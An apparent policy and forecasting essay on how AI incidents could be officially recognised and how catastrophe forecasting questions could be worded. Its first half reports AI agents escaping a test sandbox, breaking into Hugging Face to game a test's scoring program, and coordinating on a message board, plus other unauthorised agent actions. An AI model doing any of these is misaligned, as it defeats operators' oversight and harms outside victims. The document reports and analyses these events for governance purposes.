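| July 28 or 29 | Hugging Face | A technical post-mortem, with evidence from its own systems |
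| August 5 | OpenAI | A conference talk on how the agents had communicated |
| August 26 | OpenAI | A 37-page report on its own investigation |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page report on the agents' behaviour |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system, based on more than 17,000 logged actions. The company had called in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents used or whether a person had told them to attack. On July 16, a question on whether an AI agent would attack a company *without instructions* therefore could not be answered from the victim's account, and only OpenAI had the missing evidence.

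When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. It was asking as a customer whether its data had been affected. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents the next day, and it announced this on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) takes this sequence of events from the company's August report.

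Ten days had passed since July 11, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board took about 19 months on average to find a cause in its best-known cases. For a question covering one year, a ten-day delay makes s, the chance of confirmation in time, 97%. But that figure assumes the developer will admit its involvement. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet about their agents' hacking, no independent institution would have discovered it, confirmed it or required its disclosure. In this case Hugging Face would still have announced an attack by AI agents, but the public would probably not have learned whose they were.

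The date of the attack was also unclear at first. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had given one, and that Hugging Face's July 16 post had placed the incident "earlier this week". But Hugging Face had used that phrase for when it detected the intrusion, and had written that the attacker moved through its systems over a weekend. That weekend was July 11 and 12, so a question on whether the attack began before Monday, July 13 could have resolved wrongly if it relied on the Fortune report alone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* repeated a Bloomberg report that three models had taken part, but the outside investigators later found that two accounted for all or nearly all of the agents.

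### What the outside investigators could see

The investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms. They agreed on the scope with OpenAI on July 29 and spent six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free, and they used about $400,000 worth.

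The three investigators could not run the unreleased prototype behind about 95% of the agents, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the period they examined. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's response. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse them. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

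When the Safety Board uses a company's experts, its own staff stay in charge and can expel the company, but here the company under investigation issued the invitation.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what the investigators published, apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators kept the right to disclose whether a removal mattered, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One removal they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out or check its claims, and nobody has the job of reconciling the two reports.

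The account did change on one important point, which was why the models broke in. On July 21 OpenAI wrote that its models had done so to obtain the answers to their test. Five weeks later Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. A question on whether an AI system had broken into a company to steal test answers would have looked settled in July and been open to dispute by the end of August.

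Platformer pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to publish as much as it did. Common Dreams quoted Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. METR's list of what a thorough investigation needs, reported by The Decoder, includes running every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. In this investigation, METR had the interviews and most of the transcripts.

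### What counts as an SI control incident

On October 16, 2026, three agencies published advice for companies that train and test advanced AI agents: the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the standards institute NIST. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had recently told agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".

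NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an SI control incident. An event has to meet these conditions:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agents to take them.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator uses to limit the task or to ensure human oversight.

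A control incident can occur while a company is developing, testing or using an agent, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But a control incident can also involve an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves physical machinery.

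An adversary can hijack an agent by planting text for it to read, known as prompt injection, or by building hidden behaviour into the model in advance. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so an incident caused primarily by hijacking does not count as a control incident. The same reasoning excludes ordinary misuse, because a criminal who directs an agent to attack a hospital is its operator. Hoefer (2026) defends the distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. He argues that a hijacked agent and one that crosses a boundary by itself may produce similar headlines, but in the second case nobody told the system to do it. A company would also have to fix its defences against intruders after a hijacking, but the agent's own conduct if it acted by itself.

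The distinction makes sense for engineers, but it leaves out many of the disasters that forecasters worry about. An AI system that helped terrorists design a virus would have followed instructions, and hospital software that miscalculated doses might not have compromised any control, so neither event would clearly be a control incident. The definition probably does cover a recent event in which nobody was hurt. In July, according to KQED, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

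The Hugging Face attack fits the definition much better. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but it had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company. An outsider would still have had trouble proving that these actions were uninstructed, because OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, as Forlini noticed. The public has to rely on the investigators' account that the prompt limited agents to one intended method of attack. Many agents also received requests from other agents on the message board. If those requests counted as adversarial instructions, the agents that obeyed them would fall outside the definition, although the agents that started the project would not.

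A developer also has a reason to prefer the finding that an intruder hijacked its agent, because it could then present itself as a victim. A finding that the agent acted without instructions would reflect badly on how the developer trained it. The developer usually holds most of the evidence for deciding between the two.

The definition has no severity threshold beyond the word "significant". The agencies advise each company to create its own severity scores and leave a common scale to future work.

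### Reports without rulings

Under the October document, companies first meet any legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. According to National Law Review, they may then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses, and their reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. They should also notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised.

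National Law Review describes the last practice, on informing the public, as sharing information when and where the law requires it, while *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, in the minor outlet The Vanguard USA, describes it as sharing details where appropriate and "as early as feasible". In both accounts, the company publishes the information. None of the ten practices has an agency decide whether an event met the definition or announce the result.

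The first classifications have therefore come from commentators. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer wrote that this looked a lot like a control incident. He is probably right, but a question that required a federal agency to identify a control incident could not resolve Yes based on his article.

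A court may provide the first official ruling. According to National Law Review, the new definitions are likely to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If an insurance policy excluded SI control incidents, a judge might have to decide whether an event was one. The decision would be public and reasoned, but it could take years and would depend on someone suing.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, criticises the document for addressing the companies that train and test agents but not the organisations that the agents harm. It gives these delays:

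| Event | What took so long | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic detected it | 72 days |
| Breach of an Australian government portal by OpenAI's agents, June 2026 | OpenAI told the government | 84 days |
| Breach of three companies by Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Google confirmed it | About four months |

An 84-day delay would lower s for a one-year question to 77%, and a four-month delay to about 67%, assuming the company eventually discloses the incident. The same article counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, but its author thinks the true number of incidents is probably above 80. There would be no official count to resolve a question on whether there would be 50 control incidents in 2026.

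NIST may eventually improve the vocabulary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The participants wanted common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, which would cover some of the cases that the October definition leaves out. NIST has set no deadline, and guidance alone would not make anyone responsible for applying the terms.

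### Seven candidates and seven tests

The table applies the tests for a resolution source to the bodies a question writer is most likely to consider. A dash means the tests don't apply because the body makes no decisions about particular events.

| Body | Stated criteria | Duty to decide | Public, dated act | Speed | Independence | Finality | Power to find cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
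| CAISSI | Yes | No | No | – | Partly | – | No |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | – | No | – | No |
| California's emergency office | Yes | No | No | – | Partly | – | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | No | Partly | Untested | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | – | Partly | – | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
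| Public incident databases | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

CAISSI, the Force and California's office mainly receive reports. The British institute and the experts who advise the EU AI Office could raise an alarm about a dangerous model. The public databases record the dates of events. The EU AI Office comes closest to having the power to establish a cause.

**CAISSI** has the October definition and technical staff who have tested advanced models. To become a usable source, it would only have to publish a dated notice whenever it concluded that a control incident had occurred. But companies report to it voluntarily, and they might stop if each report could lead to a public finding. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Federal law keeps the Safety Board's conclusions out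 of lawsuits for damages, but the October document does not even address legal privilege.

**The Super Intelligence Force** is a White House task force that President Trump created in October 2026. It soon announced that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the reporting process. Its scope is wider than the October document's because it also covers hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's restrictions.

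An announcement by the Force would reach the whole country within hours, so it could draw more public attention than one from any other body in the table. But the Force has published no definition that a forecaster could apply in advance. It answers to a president who promotes the AI industry, and a department that buys AI systems runs its reporting process. A forecaster could therefore infer very little from its silence after an accident with a military AI system.

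**California's Office of Emergency Services** receives reports of "critical safety incidents" under a state law that took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED, the Hugging Face attack did not qualify because it killed or injured nobody, caused no catastrophic harm, and happened during a kind of safety test that the law excludes. The attack seems to meet the federal agencies' definition but not the state's, so a question that mentioned only "an official definition of an AI incident" could have resolved either way.

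The office doesn't have to make individual reports public. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary, but with the details combined and anonymized, so readers might learn that there had been two incidents but not which ones. The 15 days start only when the developer finds out about an incident. If that takes 72 days, as it did with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it could be 87 days before the office hears of it. The most useful part of the law for question writers is its threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They can copy that threshold without relying on the office.

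**The EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to it without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike the American agencies, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, so the Commission has little record of using them.

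The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert resembles the advice that an Emergency Committee gives the WHO Director-General, but the Act doesn't require the office to publish alerts or rule on them. It is also uncertain which models the Act covers. OpenAI never released the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that the Act did not cover that model, though GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market.

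**The UK AI Security Institute** is part of a government department and tests models that companies share voluntarily. OpenAI's July statement cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long and complex cyber operations. Published test results like this are public and dated, and they can warn people before anything goes wrong. But they measure a model's capabilities, and the institute has no power to investigate what a model has done.

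**The International AI Safety Report** reviews the scientific evidence about once a year. About 100 experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of some 30 countries. The edition after a catastrophe would probably discuss it, and the report's experts are more independent than any government office in the table. But they have no duty to rule on an event and rely mostly on published evidence. Anyone writing a question that used the report would also have to anticipate its wording, which is usually cautious and records disagreement.

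**Public incident databases** do best on several tests. Volunteers and editors at the AI Incident Database collect news reports, give each incident a number and a date, and publish the entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a monitor that gathers incidents from the news automatically. Both databases work quickly and don't need a developer's consent.

But database editors can only be as accurate as the press reports they rely on. An editor who recorded the Katy crash in its first week would probably have listed it as a death involving automated driving, because investigators had not yet found that the driver had overridden the system. Databases also contain thousands of small harms, so an entry is almost no evidence that a harm was large. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, judged two existing databases better suited to public accountability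 than to government use because their scope and reliability are limited.

Several groups have proposed a federal database. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, was among them in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). It mainly argued that companies could find a root cause more easily if they could see several similar incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for such a system from nine safety-critical industries, but leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. A database with that scope would not cover hijacked models, and neither does the October definition.

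The OECD has gone furthest in defining the event that forecasters care about. In 2024 it defined an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. A presidential disaster declaration similarly requires damage beyond what a state can handle. A forecasting question could use the OECD's definition, but nobody is responsible for announcing that an AI disaster has happened.

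### Emergency orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give an American official a power somewhat like the President's power to declare a disaster. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission. Like the bills for an investigations board, it will expire in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

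*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would give DHS power over AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS could order a company to slow such a system down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely. A company that ignored a shutdown order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

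Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* describes all three officials as having the power to give orders. If the bill became law, a question writer would need to check this in the law's text, because a question that counted only DHS orders would exclude one from the Commerce Secretary.

Like a disaster declaration, an emergency order would be one official's decision and would make new legal powers available. It could also be as political. An administration that wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals might be slow to shut down a leading model and quicker to act against a company it disliked.

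Presidents usually declare a major disaster after damage has occurred, but DHS would issue an order based on what a system *could* do. An order would therefore be more like a PHEIC, and it might prevent the catastrophe it warned of. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 1%, and DHS would issue an order in half of the years with one. If it also issued a precautionary order in 3% of the other years, the chance of an order in any year would be about 3.5%, and about 86% of orders would be false triggers for a question about an actual catastrophe.

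DHS could also issue no order when the danger was real. By July 28 OpenAI had deactivated the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face and restricted access to it, so DHS would have had little reason to order a shutdown. A company that acts responsibly after an accident would make an official designation less likely. The bill would generally cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, so a catastrophe caused by a small company's model or a modified open-weight one might lead to no order.

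Neither account of the bill mentions a duty to publish the orders. If DHS could keep an order secret, a question about it might resolve No while a shutdown was under way. The bill's reporting rules would not prevent this, because reports would go to DHS and not to the public.

The best question about this power would be whether DHS will order the *complete shutdown* of a named company's model by a given date. A question about any "emergency order" would also cover an order to slow a model down for a day, which should not count as a sign of catastrophe.

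### The case for an international body

Australia's government waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI about the breach of its portal, and it had no right to examine the company's systems. The day after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for international cooperation, mandatory disclosure and independent testing (Fortune, 2026). An international body could receive reports from victims anywhere and publish a single finding. It would have less reason than a national government to protect one country's companies, and forecasters would not have to choose between conflicting national findings, as they would have had to after the EgyptAir crash.

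The WHO has some of these advantages, since no government can veto a PHEIC. An AI counterpart could divide the work the same way, between a standing committee of experts and one official who decides.

Nuclear power offers a more modest model. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a scale of nuclear events from 1 to 7, and the country where an event happens normally assigns the rating. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then 5, and finally 7 a month after it began. A question about whether an AI event would reach level 5 on a similar scale would be easy to resolve, as long as its author specified which rating counted. A shared scale would also supply the severity scores that the American agencies have yet to write. But each country would rate accidents caused by its own companies, and might rate them too low.

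The greatest obstacle to a stronger body is access to evidence. When a virus crosses a border, doctors in the second country can take samples and identify it themselves, but the evidence of why an AI agent acted as it did may exist only on its developer's computers. METR and Redwood could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack even with OpenAI's cooperation, and a foreign inspector without that cooperation would learn much less.

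The countries with leading AI companies would therefore have to let the body in, and they have little incentive to. The Trump administration argues that heavy restrictions on AI would make the United States less competitive, and it has rejected the latest amendments to the international health rules. American companies now send their voluntary reports to the NSA, an intelligence agency that is unlikely to share them with rival governments. KQED noted in July that Chinese developers had disclosed no escapes from testing, but some may have gone unreported.

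Governments would also have to agree on a definition, and the federal and Californian rules already differ over the best-known incident of 2026. Agreement would take time. Governments rewrote the health regulations after SARS, and the new version took effect four years after the outbreak, even though the WHO had existed for more than half a century.

A committee of independent experts could be set up without a treaty. It could work from public evidence, as the economists who date American recessions do, and scientists who worked on the International AI Safety Report would be natural members. It could publish its criteria, decide whether each major event met them, and date those that did. It would start without official authority, and it could not compel anyone to hand over evidence. In late July 2026 it could have confirmed the attack on Hugging Face from statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI.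 If OpenAI had said nothing, the committee would have known only what Hugging Face knew, which was that AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were.

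## Writing AI catastrophe questions before such a body exists

Forecasters have put probabilities on AI catastrophes since at least 2018, although no official body exists to declare one. Question writers usually set a death toll or rely on a panel's opinion. Some of the death tolls are so high that hardly anyone would survive to resolve the question.

### How existing questions define the event

The Metaculus question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asked about a fall within any period of five years, and 413 forecasters put the chance at 35%. Forecasters on a companion question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* put the chance that AI would cause such a fall at 25%. Together, these forecasts imply a chance of about 9% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, although the two questions had different forecasters.

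The companion question's title refers to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", which suggests that the AI system has to go wrong. That would exclude an attack by terrorists who used a working system to design a virus. Another question in the series, on the date of an AI catastrophe, requires one "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)". That might include the terrorists' attack, but whoever applies the word "principally" has to rank the causes, which the National Transportation Safety Board does not do. The word "deployment" also means that a company could argue it had never deployed an unreleased model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

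Small differences in how a question measures the death toll also matter. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* defines Metaculus's Ragnarök threshold by the fall in the human population. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk counted deaths instead, with a threshold of ">10% of humans die within 5 years". The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so if a disaster killed 850 million people evenly over five years and births continued as now, the population would fall by only about 500 million, or 6%. This disaster would meet the institute's threshold but not the Metaculus one.

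*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 question from the Forecasting Research Institute on whether more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To count as AGI, an AI must, among other things, outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, and 2050 as the year if they do. An author could word a catastrophe question the same way, by asking whether most panelists will agree that AI caused a certain number of deaths.

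This method needs a panel but no government body. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project, so anyone forecasting agreement in 2050 has to imagine future panelists whom nobody has chosen. Readers can also misunderstand the result. In an earlier survey about scenarios for AI progress, the institute presented the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario as if it were that scenario's probability, and changed the wording after criticism. For example, if everyone is sure that 40% of the panel will choose a scenario, the chance that a majority will choose it is close to zero.

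| Question | Who judges | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ragnarök: was AI the cause of the catastrophe? | Metaculus' administrators | January 2100 |
| Ragnarök: did an AI catastrophe reduce the population by 95%? | Metaculus' administrators | June 2101 |
| 2022 tournament: will AI kill over 10% of humans by 2100? | Nobody; the institute scored forecasters against one another | 2022 |
| 2026 survey: will most panelists agree that AGI exists? | The panelists | Before 2100 |

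The resolution dates on Metaculus look too early. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) schedules the cause question to resolve 30 days after forecasting ends, but the Safety Board took about 19 months on average to explain much smaller disasters. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) allows nearly 18 months for the near-extinction question. But the series counts a 95% population loss that happens within 25 years, so a disaster that began in 2095 might not qualify until 2120. The administrators can resolve a question later than planned, if they survive.

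### When nobody is left to judge

If 95% of people died, about 400 million would still be alive, and one of them could conceivably resolve the question. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) sets a much more extreme threshold, to which forecasters gave a 2% chance. If that happened, nobody would be running a forecasting platform to resolve the question.

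This affects the incentive to be honest. A comment that a reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quoted, half in jest, was that forecasters should give extinction the lowest probability allowed. They would collect their points if humanity survived, and nobody would care about points if it did not. The logarithmic rule that Metaculus uses supports this. Let p be the forecaster's real probability of a catastrophe, and r the chance that anyone is left to score a Yes. The forecast that earns the most points on average is

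q = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

A forecaster who sees a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 20% chance of being scored if one happens should enter 2.2%. If the chance of being scored after a catastrophe is zero, the forecaster should enter zero.

Another reader replied that the points were worth almost nothing. He put the chance that Metaculus would exist in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user would be alive at 1%, and the chance that such a user would still care at 15%, which multiply to about one in 10,000. He argued that even a slight wish to be accurate would outweigh that, but accepted that the argument might have some force for questions with earlier deadlines.

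The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem in its 2022 tournament by scoring forecasts for dates after 2030 without waiting for the outcome. Hadshar describes the method, called reciprocal scoring, in a summary written with the institute. Forecasters gave their own probabilities and predicted the other participants' answers, and those who predicted the others best earned the highest scores. Superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier questions, gave a median chance of 2.13% that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. AI experts gave 12%, but the fifth of them with the best reciprocal scores gave 3%.

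That may not mean that the best forecasters worry less about AI, because superforecasters scored better mainly by predicting one another well, and they are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, though nobody can yet check the forecasts for 2100.

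A later study by the institute counted a collapse of civilisation as unrecoverable if, for instance, fewer than a million people remained alive for at least a million years, according to Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*. No one could ever check that threshold, though it may be a fair definition of what people fear. A question that someone has to resolve needs a disaster small enough that the judges would still be in place afterwards.

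### Panels, thresholds, official acts and compound rules

The simplest substitute for an official body is a resolution panel, a group of named people who agree in advance to judge the outcome. The organisers of Parallel Forecast, a forecasting project, set up one called the AI Forecasting Resolution Council. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting platform could send them questions. The organisers promised to say within a week whether the council would take a question, and could pick the judges for each verdict at random.

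The volunteer panel was meant partly for counterfactual questions, such as whether somebody *could* have built a program by 2020 that taught itself to play the board game Othello better than any human, even if nobody had tried. Whether AI caused a disaster is also a counterfactual question, since the judges have to work out what would have happened without the AI system. But volunteers can decline a case or lose interest, and the first round of membership was to last only about a year.

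Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that might be in the platform's top 1% by impact. A council may have only one member, and Metaculus may replace a member who is unavailable. The council's decision settles the question. Ordinary disputes go to the administrators. Forecasters who find the rules unclear can alert them, and they may clarify the wording, preferably soon after the question opens. A forecaster who first complains after the question closes needs stronger evidence. If the rules still allow two reasonable readings, the administrators often annul the question.

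A panel can weigh evidence about what caused a catastrophe, and a majority vote corrects some individual mistakes. If each of five members were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. In practice their errors would be correlated, because all five would read the same evidence, much of it from the company under suspicion.

With a numerical threshold, forecasters know in advance what counts, and an administrator can usually check the result in minutes. Resolution is harder when different counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. WHO estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly three times as many as countries had reported. A question on whether the disease would kill ten million people by the end of 2021 could have resolved either way, depending on the count used. A threshold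 also doesn't establish what caused the harm.

A question writer can also accept any of several official acts. If three bodies each independently had a 30% chance of acting in time after a real catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 66%. But if each also had a 1% chance of a false trigger, the chance of at least one false trigger would be about 3%. The benefit would probably be smaller than in this example, because all three might be waiting for the same company's records.

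Such a list goes out of date as governments rename and close agencies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* includes a question that depends on a finding by METR or a similar group. That wording would still work if METR closed, but someone would have to decide which groups counted as similar.

A compound rule combines these devices in a fixed order. For example, an official finding settles the question if one is issued by a certain date, and otherwise a panel applies the threshold. Unlike the either-or rules of some recession markets, a compound rule gives one source priority over the others. The question can then still be resolved if its main source is lost, but the rules are longer and may contradict one another. The question's author also has to decide whether the panel should still meet if the official body has investigated and found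 that AI was not the cause.

| Device | Who could bias the result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution panel | Members with jobs, grants, shares or bets that depend on AI | Several days of each member's time, if there is a case |
| Numerical threshold | Whoever counts the deaths | Very little, unless the count is close |
| List of official acts | Governments that control the listed bodies | Legal research before the question opens |
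| Compound rule | Any of these, but usually for one route only | The most work to write, plus the panel if needed |

A panel may be cheaper than it looks. If five members each worked five days at $1,000 a day, a decision would cost $25,000. If there were a 5% chance of needing a decision, the expected cost would be $1,250.

### A forecast of 0.9% for a risk of 5%

Suppose a question asks whether an official AI investigations board will declare an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030. The chance of the catastrophe is 5%, the chance that a suitable board will exist is 30%, and such a board would declare the catastrophe in time in 60% of cases. If there are no false triggers, the chance of a Yes is

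0.05 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.009, or 0.9%

A well-informed forecaster should enter 0.9%. A newspaper might then report that forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than 1%, even though the same forecasters believe it is 5%.

Changes in the forecast would be misleading too. If Congress created a board and the 30% rose to 90%, the forecast would triple to 2.7% without any change in the danger. If the chance of a catastrophe doubled to 10% while the chance of a board halved, the forecast would stay at 0.9%.

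The author can avoid this by asking three questions:

1. Will an AI catastrophe happen by the end of 2030, in the judgement of a named panel? (5%)
2. If one happens, will a suitable board exist? (30%)
3. If one happens and such a board exists, will the board declare it in time? (60%)

The 5% estimates the risk of a catastrophe, and the 30% and 60% indicate whether governments will be ready for one. The question about the board has to begin "If one happens" because governments often create institutions after disasters, just as they rewrote the international health regulations after SARS. If the chance of a board were 30% in general but 50% after a catastrophe, the combined figure would be 1.5%.

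A drawback of splitting is that the question on whether the board would act in time would count only if there were both a catastrophe and a board, which has a 1.5% chance. The platform would almost certainly annul it, so forecasters would learn nothing about their accuracy. Its main use would be to show what forecasters assume.

The Ragnarök series already separates the chance of a catastrophe from its cause. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed this idea further in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They estimated how informative each answer would be. By that measure, a question about a future AI board might rank low, because the board's existence would be stronger evidence about politics than about danger.

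### A model question

This draft uses a compound rule with a panel as the fallback. It would open in January 2027.

**Will an AI system cause at least 1,000 deaths in an incident that begins before 2031?**

- **Event.** The incident must begin between January 1, 2027, and December 31, 2030 (UTC), and kill at least 1,000 people within a year of its start. Deaths in separate events count together only if the same fault, attack or plan led to them. Deaths of people whom armed forces meant to attack do not count.
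- **Cause.** An AI system is software that relies on machine learning. It caused the incident if fewer than 1,000 people would probably have died had people or ordinary software done its work instead. It does not have to be the only or main cause. Human orders, misuse or poor supervision do not rule an incident out.
- **Source.** The question resolves Yes if a source body publishes a final report, by June 30, 2033, with findings that meet the causal standard. The source bodies are the US National Transportation Safety Board, any board that Congress creates to investigate AI or cyber incidents, the European Commission, and an official inquiry in any country where people died. Preliminary reports do not count. The death toll may come from another government or United Nations report.
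- **Extra time.** Forecasting closes on December 31, 2030. The next 30 months are for investigations, and incidents that begin in them do not count.
- **Successor body.** If a source body closes or loses its power to investigate, the body that takes over its cases replaces it.
- **Fallback panel.** Before the question opens, the platform names five paid members and three substitutes. None may work for, own shares in or receive money from an AI developer, or forecast on this question. The panel decides if source bodies contradict one another, or if an incident with at least 1,000 deaths and a credible claim of AI involvement has no final report by June 30, 2033. By September 30, 2033, a majority decides, on public evidence, whether the incident more likely than not meets the rules, and publishes its reasons. If no incident qualifies for review and no source body has found one, the question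 resolves No.
- **Annulment.** The platform annuls the question only if fewer than three panel members can serve when the panel has to decide, or if a majority finds that the rules allow both answers. The lack of an official finding is not a reason for annulment. Reports published after the question resolves do not change the result.

The threshold of 1,000 deaths is high enough to exclude most accidents and low enough that the panel would almost certainly survive. The draft leaves out financial losses, which would need a separate question. It does not require anyone to rank the causes, so a case like the Uber crash in Tempe would not be excluded merely because a human operator was also at fault.

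The annulment rule is narrow because evidence is more likely to be thin after a real catastrophe than in an uneventful year. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, and a looser rule would annul one in five questions where a catastrophe occurred and none where it didn't. The chance of a Yes among the remaining questions would be 4/99, or about 4.0%, so a forecast of that chance would understate the risk.

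Under the same assumptions, an official body would settle 18% of real catastrophes. If the panel recognised 85% of the others, the question would resolve YES for about 88% of all real catastrophes. Forecasters should then enter 4.4% instead of 0.9%, again ignoring false triggers.

### Four cases

If an AI system running a chemical plant caused an explosion in March 2028 that killed 1,400 people, and a quick official inquiry published its final report that November, the question would resolve Yes. A police statement blaming the AI system in the first week would not count. Waiting for the final report protects the question from early mistakes like those after the Tesla crash in Katy, but it delays resolution by eight months.

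Suppose a faulty update to hospital software in December 2030 leads to overdoses that kill 1,100 patients. If the inquiry takes 28 months, as long as the slowest of the eight Safety Board cases, it reports in April 2033 and the question resolves Yes. If it takes 32 months, it misses the June deadline and the case goes to the panel. The panel can still use the report if it comes out in August, before the vote.

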